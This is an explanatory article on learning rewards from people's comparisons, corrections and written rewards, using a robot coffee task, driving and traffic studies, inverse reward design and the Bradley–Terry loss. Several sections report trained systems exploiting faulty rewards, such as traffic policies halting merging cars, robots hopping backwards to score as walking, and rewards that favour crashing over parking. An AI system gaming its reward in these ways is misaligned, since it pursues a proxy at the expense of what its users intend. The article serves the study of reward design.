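# Learning a reward from a user's comparisons and corrections, and what ambiguous feedback costs

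## What a reward is and why a user's intent is hard to state

Reward learning is a branch of reinforcement learning in which a machine's objective comes from people's reactions to its behaviour instead of from a score an engineer defined in advance. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these rewards alone determine whether a decision counts as optimal, and that a designer has to define them. A mismatch between the reward and what the designer wants is called reward misspecification, and a system trained under it gets better at the wrong thing. Reward learning tries to avoid this by fitting the rewards to people's judgements and corrections. But those judgements can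 also be ambiguous, and much of the research concerns the problems this ambiguity causes.

### The coffee task

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot arm carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person, both in simulation and on real hardware. The task is simple enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

A *state* is the situation of the arm and its surroundings at one moment: the angles of the joints, the tilt of the cup, and the positions of the laptop and the person. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. Running the policy from start to goal produces a *trajectory*, a record of states and actions over time. In the simulated coffee task, each trajectory has 21 waypoints. A *segment* is a short clip of a trajectory. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people segments of one to two seconds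 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and training searches for the policy whose trajectories collect the highest total. A *reward model* is a reward function that a program has learned from feedback.

For the coffee task the reward function has a simple form. Merker and colleagues describe each state by four *features*, meaning measurable aspects of the task: the gripper's horizontal distance to the laptop, its height above the table, its horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup is. The reward of a state s is a weighted sum,

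R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + θ₃φ₃(s) + θ₄φ₄(s),

where φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i and θᵢ is its weight. Adding up R(s) over all the states of a trajectory gives the reward of the trajectory.

Changing the weights can change which run scores higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the direct run adds up to 1 unit of tilt, 6 of closeness to the laptop and 2 of closeness to the person, while a detour around the laptop adds up to 2, 1 and 5. With a penalty of one point per unit, the direct run scores −9 and the detour scores −8, so the detour is better. If the penalty for closeness to the person is doubled, the scores become −11 and −13, so the direct run is better. A user who has asked the arm to keep clear of both laptops and people has therefore not specified which run to choose.

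### What "bring me the coffee" leaves out

The instruction "bring me the coffee" specifies where the cup should end up, but not the speed of the arm, the tilt of the cup or the distance from people, although most users would object at once to a run that got any of these badly wrong. A user's *implicit intent* is what they want from a task but have not stated, including how it should be done. Even a careful list of features tends to be incomplete. Speed is not among the four features above, so a reward built from them gives the same score whether the cup passes close to someone quickly or slowly, provided it goes through the same positions at the same angles. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) write in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that, for real-world tasks, it is impossible to specify beforehand every feature that users might care about.

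A few more words from the user can still leave their intent unclear. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) simulated coffee delivery with five features, each of which a user could seek, avoid or ignore. This gives 242 distinct preferences (three options for each of five features, minus the case where the user ignores all five), even when every feature the user cares about matters equally. An instruction like "Stay away" narrows these down only a little, because it could refer to the laptop, the table or the person.

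Judging a finished run is much easier than specifying one. Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it. In their best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. It was unclear how anyone would write a suitable reward for this by hand. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the backflip is not evidence about untrained users, though paid contractors supplied the comparisons for most of the standard robot tasks. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that a trainer need not be good at a task to judge it, and cite an experiment in which the trained system outperformed its trainers.

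A user can recognise that a run is bad, however, without knowing which feature went wrong. In a study by Merker and colleagues, twelve people taught a real robot arm the coffee task. The researchers told them all four goals and reminded them before each round, but the robot's earlier training had deliberately neglected one feature, either the laptop or the person. Participants who only watched the robot carry out a run before teaching it again frequently misidentified the neglected feature. When the robot named the feature in a sentence, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising it. The sample is small and this finding rests on participants' own reports, but participants knew the list of features, which made the task easier for them than for an ordinary user, who has no list.

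Weights are even harder to state. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up on the same task, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) quote a participant who was not "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". This is only one remark, but the difficulty is understandable. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of runs unchanged, so only the ratios matter. To state a ratio, the user would have to say how many centimetres of clearance a degree of tilt is worth, which people do not normally know.

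### Intent, signal and inference

The user's intent, the user's signal and the system's inference may therefore differ. In the coffee task, the intent is a set of true weights, usually written θ*. The signal is whatever the user did, such as a sentence, a push or a choice between two clips. The inference is the system's estimate of the weights, or a probability for each possible set of weights. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply this distinction even to a reward written out in full, which they treat as one more piece of evidence about the intended reward.

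Demonstrations can misrepresent a user's intent when the user's attention is limited. For example, a teacher who guides a robot arm by hand may concentrate on keeping the cup level and so pass the laptop at a different distance each time. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature an attention level βᵢ. The probability that the teacher demonstrates a given trajectory then rises exponentially with the sum of βᵢθᵢφᵢ over the features, where θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about a feature and φᵢ is the feature's value. Because attention and weight enter the formula only as a product, a feature the teacher does not care about (θᵢ = 0) and a feature the teacher neglected (βᵢ = 0) have the same effect on the data, and more demonstrations given in the same way will not distinguish them. A program that interprets the varying distance as indifference will later move the cup uncomfortably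 close to the laptop. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer a machine to adopt.

A program can misread an accurate signal if its assumptions about the person are wrong. Jeon and colleagues interpret every signal as a choice, so the designer has to specify what the person was choosing between and which robot behaviour each option stands for. For example, a person who presses the off switch could have done nothing instead, so pressing it expresses a preference for the robot stopping immediately over completing its run. In other cases nobody observes the options, and a wrong guess about them distorts the inference even when the person signalled faithfully. A missing feature causes a similar problem. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot carries a cup over a laptop and the person pushes the arm aside. If the program's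 features don't include distance to the laptop, it must either attribute the push to something else or detect that it has no good explanation. Their method does the latter, then asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

Language assistants raise the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the user's prompt as the state and the reply as the action. In one of its examples, taken from a dataset of human judgements, someone asked for the name of the South African president. One reply was just "Jacob Zuma". The preferred reply named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. It was more up to date, longer and more cautious, and a single choice does not show which of these the person valued. Such a choice is *ambiguous*, meaning that several intents would explain it about equally well. The term also covers a choice that the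 person could easily have made the other way.

Researchers can't observe a real user's θ*, so it is difficult to measure how far an inference is from it. Many experiments therefore replace the person with a *simulated teacher*, a program that answers from a known reward, so that researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one. Simulated teachers cost less than human ones and give repeatable answers. They may also be easier to learn from than people, because the reward they answer from usually fits the form the experimenter chose.

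### The signals available

The most explicit signal is a *written reward*, a formula or piece of code that scores each situation. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), practitioners usually produce one by informal trial and error, adjusting it until the behaviour looks acceptable.

In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task, here by moving the arm along a good path, and the program assumes that this path is better than most others the person could have shown. Demonstrations are informative but tiring. Using a standard workload questionnaire, Merker and colleagues recorded an average physical demand of 31.7 for demonstrations and 3.8 for comparisons. These scores came from separate groups of twelve people, and the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

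A *comparison* begins with a *query*, which usually asks the person which of two behaviours is better. The answer is a *pairwise preference*. Contractors in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to answer a typical query. Kharyal and colleagues stress that such an answer shows which behaviour is better, but not by how much or whether either is good. A user shown two runs that both spill the coffee can at best call them equal. Most programs convert these answers into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of how much its reward exceeds the other's.

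A *correction* is a change the person makes to the system's behaviour or output, such as pushing the arm away from the laptop halfway through a run. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. They treat the corrected path as better than the one it replaced, but not necessarily ideal, and also use when the person stepped in as evidence.

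An *answer in words* can name a feature, unlike a choice between two clips, but it can be as vague as "Stay away". Hwang and colleagues address this by giving a language model both the sentence and a demonstration. If the demonstrated path bends around a laptop, the user probably meant the laptop. Different kinds of feedback can support one another in this way, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains a single reward model on all three kinds named in its title.

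### From small problems to language assistants

Learning from preferences began on small problems. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Some early systems had four degrees of freedom or a handful of discrete states, and researchers coded their features by hand. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. They trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and players of Atari video games while asking people about less than 1% of the system's interactions. Liu and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model. OpenAI first trained the model on answers that people wrote, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its outputs, and finally optimised the model against that reward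 while penalising it for drifting too far from where it started. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came into use in the same period. Later variants skip the separate reward model (direct preference optimisation, from 2023), take the feedback from another AI system, or use rewards that a program can verify. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) caution that work in this line conflates costs, rewards and preferences, which are different kinds of thing.

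A designer who wants to recover one user's intent starts by drafting a reward, by hand or with a language model's help. The designer then fits a reward to the user's comparisons, chooses which comparisons to ask for next, and decides what to do with unclear answers. Corrections and clarifying questions can supply what comparisons miss, and a language model can rewrite the reward code after each of the user's choices. Each step takes some of the user's time, so the designer has to plan how to use a limited amount of feedback, and afterwards has to check whether the finished reward matches what the user meant.

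## Writing the reward by hand and what gets lost

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward within the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error, 18 had judged their drafts by watching the system after training, and seven had caught a system exploiting a loophole. When asked where their first draft came from, with several answers allowed, 15 mentioned intuition, 15 had reused someone else's reward, and only ten had started from a statement of what would count as good performance.

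A *sparse* reward gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This matches the goal exactly, but an untrained system may almost never succeed by chance, so it has little to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for things that seem to lead towards success. This is called *reward shaping*, and it produces a *dense* reward. But the added rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall.

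### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a simple simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent, a simulated creature controlled by the policy, lives on a small square grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. On each of its 200 steps, it can move, eat or drink. It counts as hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

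The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In a one-hour session, participants set these numbers, chose a training algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents. All of them had studied or used reinforcement learning, but the group ranged from one postdoctoral researcher and 17 doctoral students to seven advanced undergraduates, so the word "expert" overstates the experience of some of them.

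The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it, then comparing how often the agent ate under that policy and under the best policy for the plain success reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% failed to encode the task, and a weak training algorithm can't explain this because the researchers computed the best policies directly. Bad luck may explain a few of the failures. The corners changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, and participants tried only about four different rewards on average, so some probably saw little of the layout with opposite corners.

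As they worked, 83% of participants chose the rewards by judging how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. This helps explain why hand-written rewards go wrong. Training maximises the total reward over time, so a mildly good state that the agent can stay in indefinitely may beat an excellent one that it has to walk to.

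### One participant's reward, worked through

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This reasoning led to the following reward.

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

An agent that stands at the water and never eats is always hungry and is thirsty on about one step in ten, so it earns about 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

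An agent that does the job properly eats until it gets thirsty, which takes about 10 steps on average, and earns 1 per step. It then walks to the water, hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step, and walks back, only hungry, at 0.3 per step. If the food and water are d steps apart, the whole cycle earns 10 − d + 0.3d over 10 + 2d steps. P25 used a 4×4 grid, where the shortest distance is 3 steps and the longest, going around the walls, is 9. At 3 steps the agent earns 7.9/16 = 0.49 per step, well above the 0.17 for standing at the water. At 9 steps it earns only 3.7/28 = 0.13 per step, so an agent trained perfectly on this reward would stand at the water and never eat.

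This calculation ignores discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. It also assumes that the agent never gets thirsty on the way back to the food, which makes eating look better than it is. The chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%, and a thirsty agent has to turn around. Counting those wasted trips lowers the average to about 0.3 at the short distance and slightly below zero at the long one, so eating is still the better choice only at the short distance.

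A designer can put every state in the right order and still get the wrong behaviour. P25's ranking of the four states was reasonable, and changing one number would have fixed the reward without altering the ranking. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty were −0.3 instead of 0.3, standing at the water would earn −0.37 per step. By the same rough calculation, eating with the water 9 steps away would earn more, at (10 − 9 − 2.7)/28 = −0.06.

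People can make this mistake even when they know about it. Another participant, P23, remarked that it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water collecting it. But P23's own reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

A reward can also be correct but work only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues found 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried another reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms, but didn't submit it. P20, for example, tried a reward with which one algorithm's agents were not hungry for about 28 steps per 200-step episode during training. P20 instead submitted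 a reward with larger numbers in different proportions, and the same algorithm's agents were then not hungry for only about one step every five episodes.

The 68% figure uses a fairly low threshold for "clearly better", an advantage of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. When the researchers instead averaged performance across all three algorithms, the share fell to 46%. The study also offered a bonus to the ten participants whose combination of reward, algorithm and settings performed best, which gave people some financial incentive to fit the reward to their algorithm and settings.

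The researchers' computer experiments don't have this problem. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards with the same algorithm, changing only how heavily it discounted later rewards. Between two of the settings, the rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. For 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlation between any two algorithms was at most 0.25. So when a designer adjusts a reward until the behaviour looks right, some of the adjustment may compensate for quirks of the algorithm, and the reward may stop working with a different algorithm.

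Much of this tuning was unnecessary. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain success reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped theirs. The habit persists in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), where 10 of 11 people tuning a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, chose a dense reward over a sparse one. Their weights for tilt, distance, crashes and safe landings varied widely, although they all had the same task. That study and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also tested the trajectory alignment coefficient, which scores how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's.

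### Published rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars, published between 2017 and 2020, mostly at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They judged that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Such bonuses and penalties can do harm. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

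Knox and colleagues also proposed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward, several of which require no training. One is to compare the scores of two drives when everyone would agree which is better. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten papers they studied most closely, and in seven of the nine the crash scored higher, because the reward for progress before the collision outweighed the penalty for the collision.

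Another check is to calculate how much risk a reward allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completed trip scores 100, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −900 and a parked car scores 0. If nine trips in ten succeed, the average is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, the same as staying parked. At any higher success rate, driving scores higher than staying parked. On a 10 km route, that threshold is about 95 km driven per crash.

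Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even point for the nine published rewards and compared it with the crash rates of human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score better than a parked car. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but neither caveat does much to reduce a difference that large.

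Designers can reasonably argue for a lenient crash penalty, because a car that has only begun to learn crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty may teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives tolerably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer still has to write down the true penalty. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Lenient penalties probably remained because the designers stopped adjusting once the simulated car behaved acceptably.

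Setting the weights is difficult partly because the features come in different units, as they do in the coffee task. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. This is plausible because governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Even with a common unit, choosing what to measure is hard. The fraction of the route completed is a natural measure of progress, but a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway would score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The researchers would much rather use the second.

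### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such mistakes by deliberately writing nine faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They paired each faulty reward with a "true" one, then trained policies on the faulty reward and scored them on the true one. They sorted the faults into three types.

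A reward has *wrong weights* when it includes the right considerations but weights them incorrectly. In one traffic simulation, the true reward penalised both long commutes and unnecessary manoeuvres, but the faulty one penalised lane changes too lightly. As the researchers trained larger neural networks on the faulty reward, performance on the true reward fell. For a highway bottleneck, they classed 9 of 12 policies trained on wrongly weighted rewards as problematic.

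With a *wrong measure*, the reward tracks a different quantity from the one the designer cares about. In a simulation where cars join a highway from a side road, the researchers rewarded average speed instead of average commute time. Small networks learned to let the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the merging cars altogether. This raised the average speed because the highway carried many more cars than the side road, but the stopped cars never reached their destinations. The researchers classed 7 of 23 policies as problematic here.

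A reward with the *wrong scope* uses a suitable measure but applies it to only part of the situation. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. In the simulated version, the reward counted speeds only near the merge, and 9 of 16 policies were problematic.

These counts show that each fault can do damage, but not how often it does in practice. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and left out the ambiguous ones. Four of the nine faulty rewards did no harm to the true objective, so a reward can evidently be somewhat wrong and still produce good behaviour.

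It is hard to tell in advance which errors are harmless. In most of the simulations, the faulty and true rewards rose and fell together across runs, even in cases where training on the faulty reward eventually reduced the true one. A designer who checked the faulty reward against ordinary behaviour would have seen no problem. In four of the nine cases, the damage appeared suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so good results with a small network did not guarantee good results with a larger one.

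The glucose simulation also raises the question of whose intent the reward should express. Its faulty reward measured only the patient's health risk, while its "true" reward measured the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. At these prices, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the supposedly faulty reward.

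Hand-written rewards in current use also leave out much of the implicit intent behind their tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a standard set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Its researchers scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both scored about as well on the walking and crawling rewards as the best trained policies. The researchers also trained 67 policies with other rewards, some of them written by language models. Nine of these policies earned more than 75% of the available hand-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the researchers, but hopping backwards is clearly not walking. In another benchmark, a robot scratching a patient's itchy arm scored well even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons,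 enough to cause severe pain.

A more systematic way of writing rewards might prevent some of these errors. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that the designer list a task's objectives and keep asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, so trip duration can replace them. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, removes measures that duplicate one another, and sets the weights by asking a person to compare outcomes. Choosing the measures still takes judgement. In Shi and Knox's example, peak acceleration stands in for collisions, but a reward based on it would penalise a driver for braking hard to avoid a collision.

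### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) accepts that the written reward will be inaccurate and changes how the machine interprets it, whereas the approaches so far try to make the reward more accurate. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in them, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but weak evidence about anything else.

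To make this precise, let w be the weights the designer wrote, θ the weights the designer intended, and M the environment the designer had in mind. Training on w produces a policy, and running that policy in M produces certain average feature totals, written φ(w). In the coffee task these would be total tilt, closeness to the laptop and so on. The true reward that this behaviour earns is the weighted sum θ·φ(w). The method assumes that the designer was more likely to write w the better the resulting behaviour really was:

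P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(w)).

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 the written reward is random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks a reward that leads to the best behaviour available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intent:

P(θ | w, M) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ·φ(w)) / Z(θ).

P(θ) is the probability of that intent before anyone has seen the written reward. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β θ·φ(w′)) over every reward w′ the designer could have written. Without dividing by Z(θ), we would judge an intent that gives every behaviour a high score to be likely whatever the designer wrote.

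The two coffee runs described earlier illustrate the formula. The direct run had 1 unit of tilt, 6 of closeness to the laptop and 2 of closeness to the person, and the detour had 2, 1 and 5. Suppose a designer writes a penalty of one point per unit for everything, which leads the arm to take the detour, that the only alternative was a reward leading to the direct run, and that β = 1. If the designer meant equal penalties, the detour is worth −8 and the direct run −9, so the probability of writing this reward was e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹) = 0.73. If the designer minds closeness to the person twice as much, the detour is worth −13 and the direct run −11, so the probability was 0.12. Starting from even odds between these two possibilities, the program should be 86% confident that the designer meant equal penalties.

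Now suppose the designer tested the reward in an empty room. Closeness to a person is zero in both runs, so the detour is worth −3 and the direct run −7 under either intent. The written reward is therefore equally likely under either intent, and the odds stay even. The penalty the designer wrote for closeness to people had no effect in the empty room, so the program learns nothing from its value.

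Maximising the average reward over all the possible intents ignores how much they differ. If unfamiliar terrain is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero and the machine will drive straight across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the machine plan cautiously instead. It samples possible intents, scores each trajectory by its lowest reward under any of them, and picks the trajectory with the highest score. For the arm that learned its reward in the empty room and now meets a person, the worst case is −11 for the direct run and −13 for the detour, so it takes the direct run and stays further from the person. It would have chosen the detour if it had taken the written reward literally.

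The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid they called Lavaland. The design environment contained a target, dirt and grass, and the written reward covered only those. The test environment was 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numbers of raw sensor data per square, with no feature for lava. In another version, lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another. Robots that took the written reward literally ended up in lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design with cautious planning. The advantage was least clear when the robot first sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target before applying the reward.

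The researchers chose the rewards for this experiment themselves, at random in the simpler versions, so the results show that the method works if its model of the designer is right. Hungry Thirsty offers some evidence about that model. Many participants wrote rewards that were valid when the food was near and invalid when it was far. Inverse reward design predicts this pattern, and Booth and colleagues take it as support for the approach. But the model treats mistakes as random slips that are rarer the more serious they are, while most of the participants made the same mistake, judging states one at a time. A program that doesn't account for this bias will misinterpret the resulting rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors of this kind.

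The method has other drawbacks. Calculating Z(θ) means finding the best policy for every reward the designer might have written, which is impossible for all but the smallest problems, so the researchers approximated it. One of their approximations treats the designer as having demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times instead of writing a reward. The true reward also has to be among the possibilities the program considers, which in these experiments were weighted sums of the available features. Finally, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers thought it would be better to ask the designer when the robot is uncertain.

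### A separate reward for each environment

If a written reward is only evidence about one setting, a designer need not write a single reward that works everywhere. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward for each environment, then had a program combine them. They wanted to avoid tuning one reward across several environments at once, where a change that fixes the behaviour in one can break it in another.

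The program combines the rewards by multiplying the likelihoods. With written rewards w₁ to w_N for environments M₁ to M_N,

P(θ | all the written rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(w₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(w_N | θ, M_N),

where each factor has the form used in inverse reward design. The written rewards can contradict one another, because each only has to produce good behaviour in its own environment. The robot then acts on the average of the resulting distribution, so this version gives up the cautious planning.

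Unlike the Lavaland experiment, this one involved people. Thirty participants recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds, both separately and all together. A second study used a robot arm with seven joints moving around a person and fragile objects. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it easier. Combining the separate rewards also led to better results in new environments, with 69.8% less *regret*, the true reward lost by not acting optimally. Participants in the grid study always wrote the separate rewards first, so practice can't explain the advantage of that method there.

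To measure regret, however, the researchers showed participants the ideal path and asked for a reward that would reproduce it. This tests whether people can turn a known behaviour into numbers, which is easier than working out what they want. The benefit of writing separate rewards was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. When every environment contained all of them, writing separate rewards was about as good as writing one. For the coffee arm, this suggests designing one reward for a room with a laptop and another for a room with a person, as long as the rooms share something, such as the tilt of the cup, that lets the program put the two sets of weights on the same scale.

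### When a hand-written reward is the better choice

Writing the reward by hand makes most sense when a program can check for success and the training algorithm can learn from that check alone. Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards across four algorithms, and for two of the algorithms the plain success reward came first, ahead of every reward that participants had shaped. None of the experiments in this section trained language models, but some language models now learn from hand-written rewards of this sort, which a program can verify. If the algorithm needs more help, Booth and colleagues advise writing one reward to define the task and a separate one to adjust for the algorithm, so that the designer can change the second without losing track of the first.

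Tasks whose outcomes already share a unit are also good candidates for a hand-written reward. Knox and colleagues mention stock trading and tax collection, where the objective is an amount of money, so the designer doesn't have to guess how to weight different outcomes.

A written reward also has the advantage that other people can read it and work out by hand, before any training, whether it scores a crash above a parked car. The same tests apply to a learned reward, but if it is a large neural network, nobody can see from its formula what it leaves out. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they consider blind trust in it unacceptable where safety is at stake.

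The coffee task meets only some of these conditions. A program can easily check whether the cup has arrived and is still upright, so a designer may as well write that part of the reward by hand. But how close the arm may come to a person to stay clear of a laptop differs between users, and it has no natural unit or test for success.

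## Fitting a reward to pairwise comparisons

To learn a reward from a user's choices between pairs of runs, a program needs an assumption about how those choices depend on the reward the user has in mind. It can then search for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely.

### The formula and the loss

Call two segments A and B, and let R(A) and R(B) be the rewards that the reward model predicts for them, added up over their steps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person prefers A is

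P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

With predicted totals of 2 and 1, the formula gives 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probabilities to the answers people actually gave. The usual measure is the *cross-entropy loss*,

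loss = −Σ [μ_A ln P(A over B) + μ_B ln P(B over A)],

where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs, and μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose B. Training changes the reward model in small steps that reduce the total. The pull on the difference R(A) − R(B) is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other answer, 0.27 if the person chooses A and 0.73 if they choose B, so surprising answers change the reward most.

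People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 71%. The allowance matters more when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is 10 under the plain formula but only 3 with the allowance, so a single mistake distorts the reward much less.

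The program records a tie as half a choice for each clip. For the pair with totals of 2 and 1, a tie gives a loss of 0.81. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the two totals are equal, so fitting to ties moves the totals closer together. If the person says they can't compare the clips, the program discards the pair. The instructions for one task, balancing a pendulum, included a warning to expect many ties where the pendulum had already fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen.

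When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the coffee task, this procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two runs' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, the detour has one more unit of tilt than the direct run, five fewer units of closeness to the laptop and three more units of closeness to the person. A user who picks the detour probably cares enough about avoiding the laptop to accept more tilt and more closeness to the person. For a language model, engineers usually take a pretrained model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it with the same loss.

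Comparisons leave some things about the reward undetermined. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both totals equally, so the user's answers can't reveal the constant. But the constant can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is two points too high at every step, the agent gains a point per step instead, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, so that a policy could not gain or lose by finishing sooner.

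### The training loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons while the policy was still learning. They began with clips of an untrained policy, which supplied a quarter of the comparisons for the robot tasks and 500 comparisons for each Atari game. They then repeated the following steps.

1. The current policy acts in the simulation and produces new trajectories.
2. The program cuts these into clips of one to two seconds and draws ten times as many candidate pairs as the person will see. An ensemble of three reward models predicts the answer to each pair, and the program keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. This is a rough substitute for choosing the most informative question.
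3. A person watches both clips and picks one, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
4. The program refits the three reward models. Each one trains on its own random sample of the answers, with about 37% held out to check that it isn't merely memorising them. The program puts the three outputs on a common scale and averages them.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of this averaged reward.
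6. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the cycle repeats.

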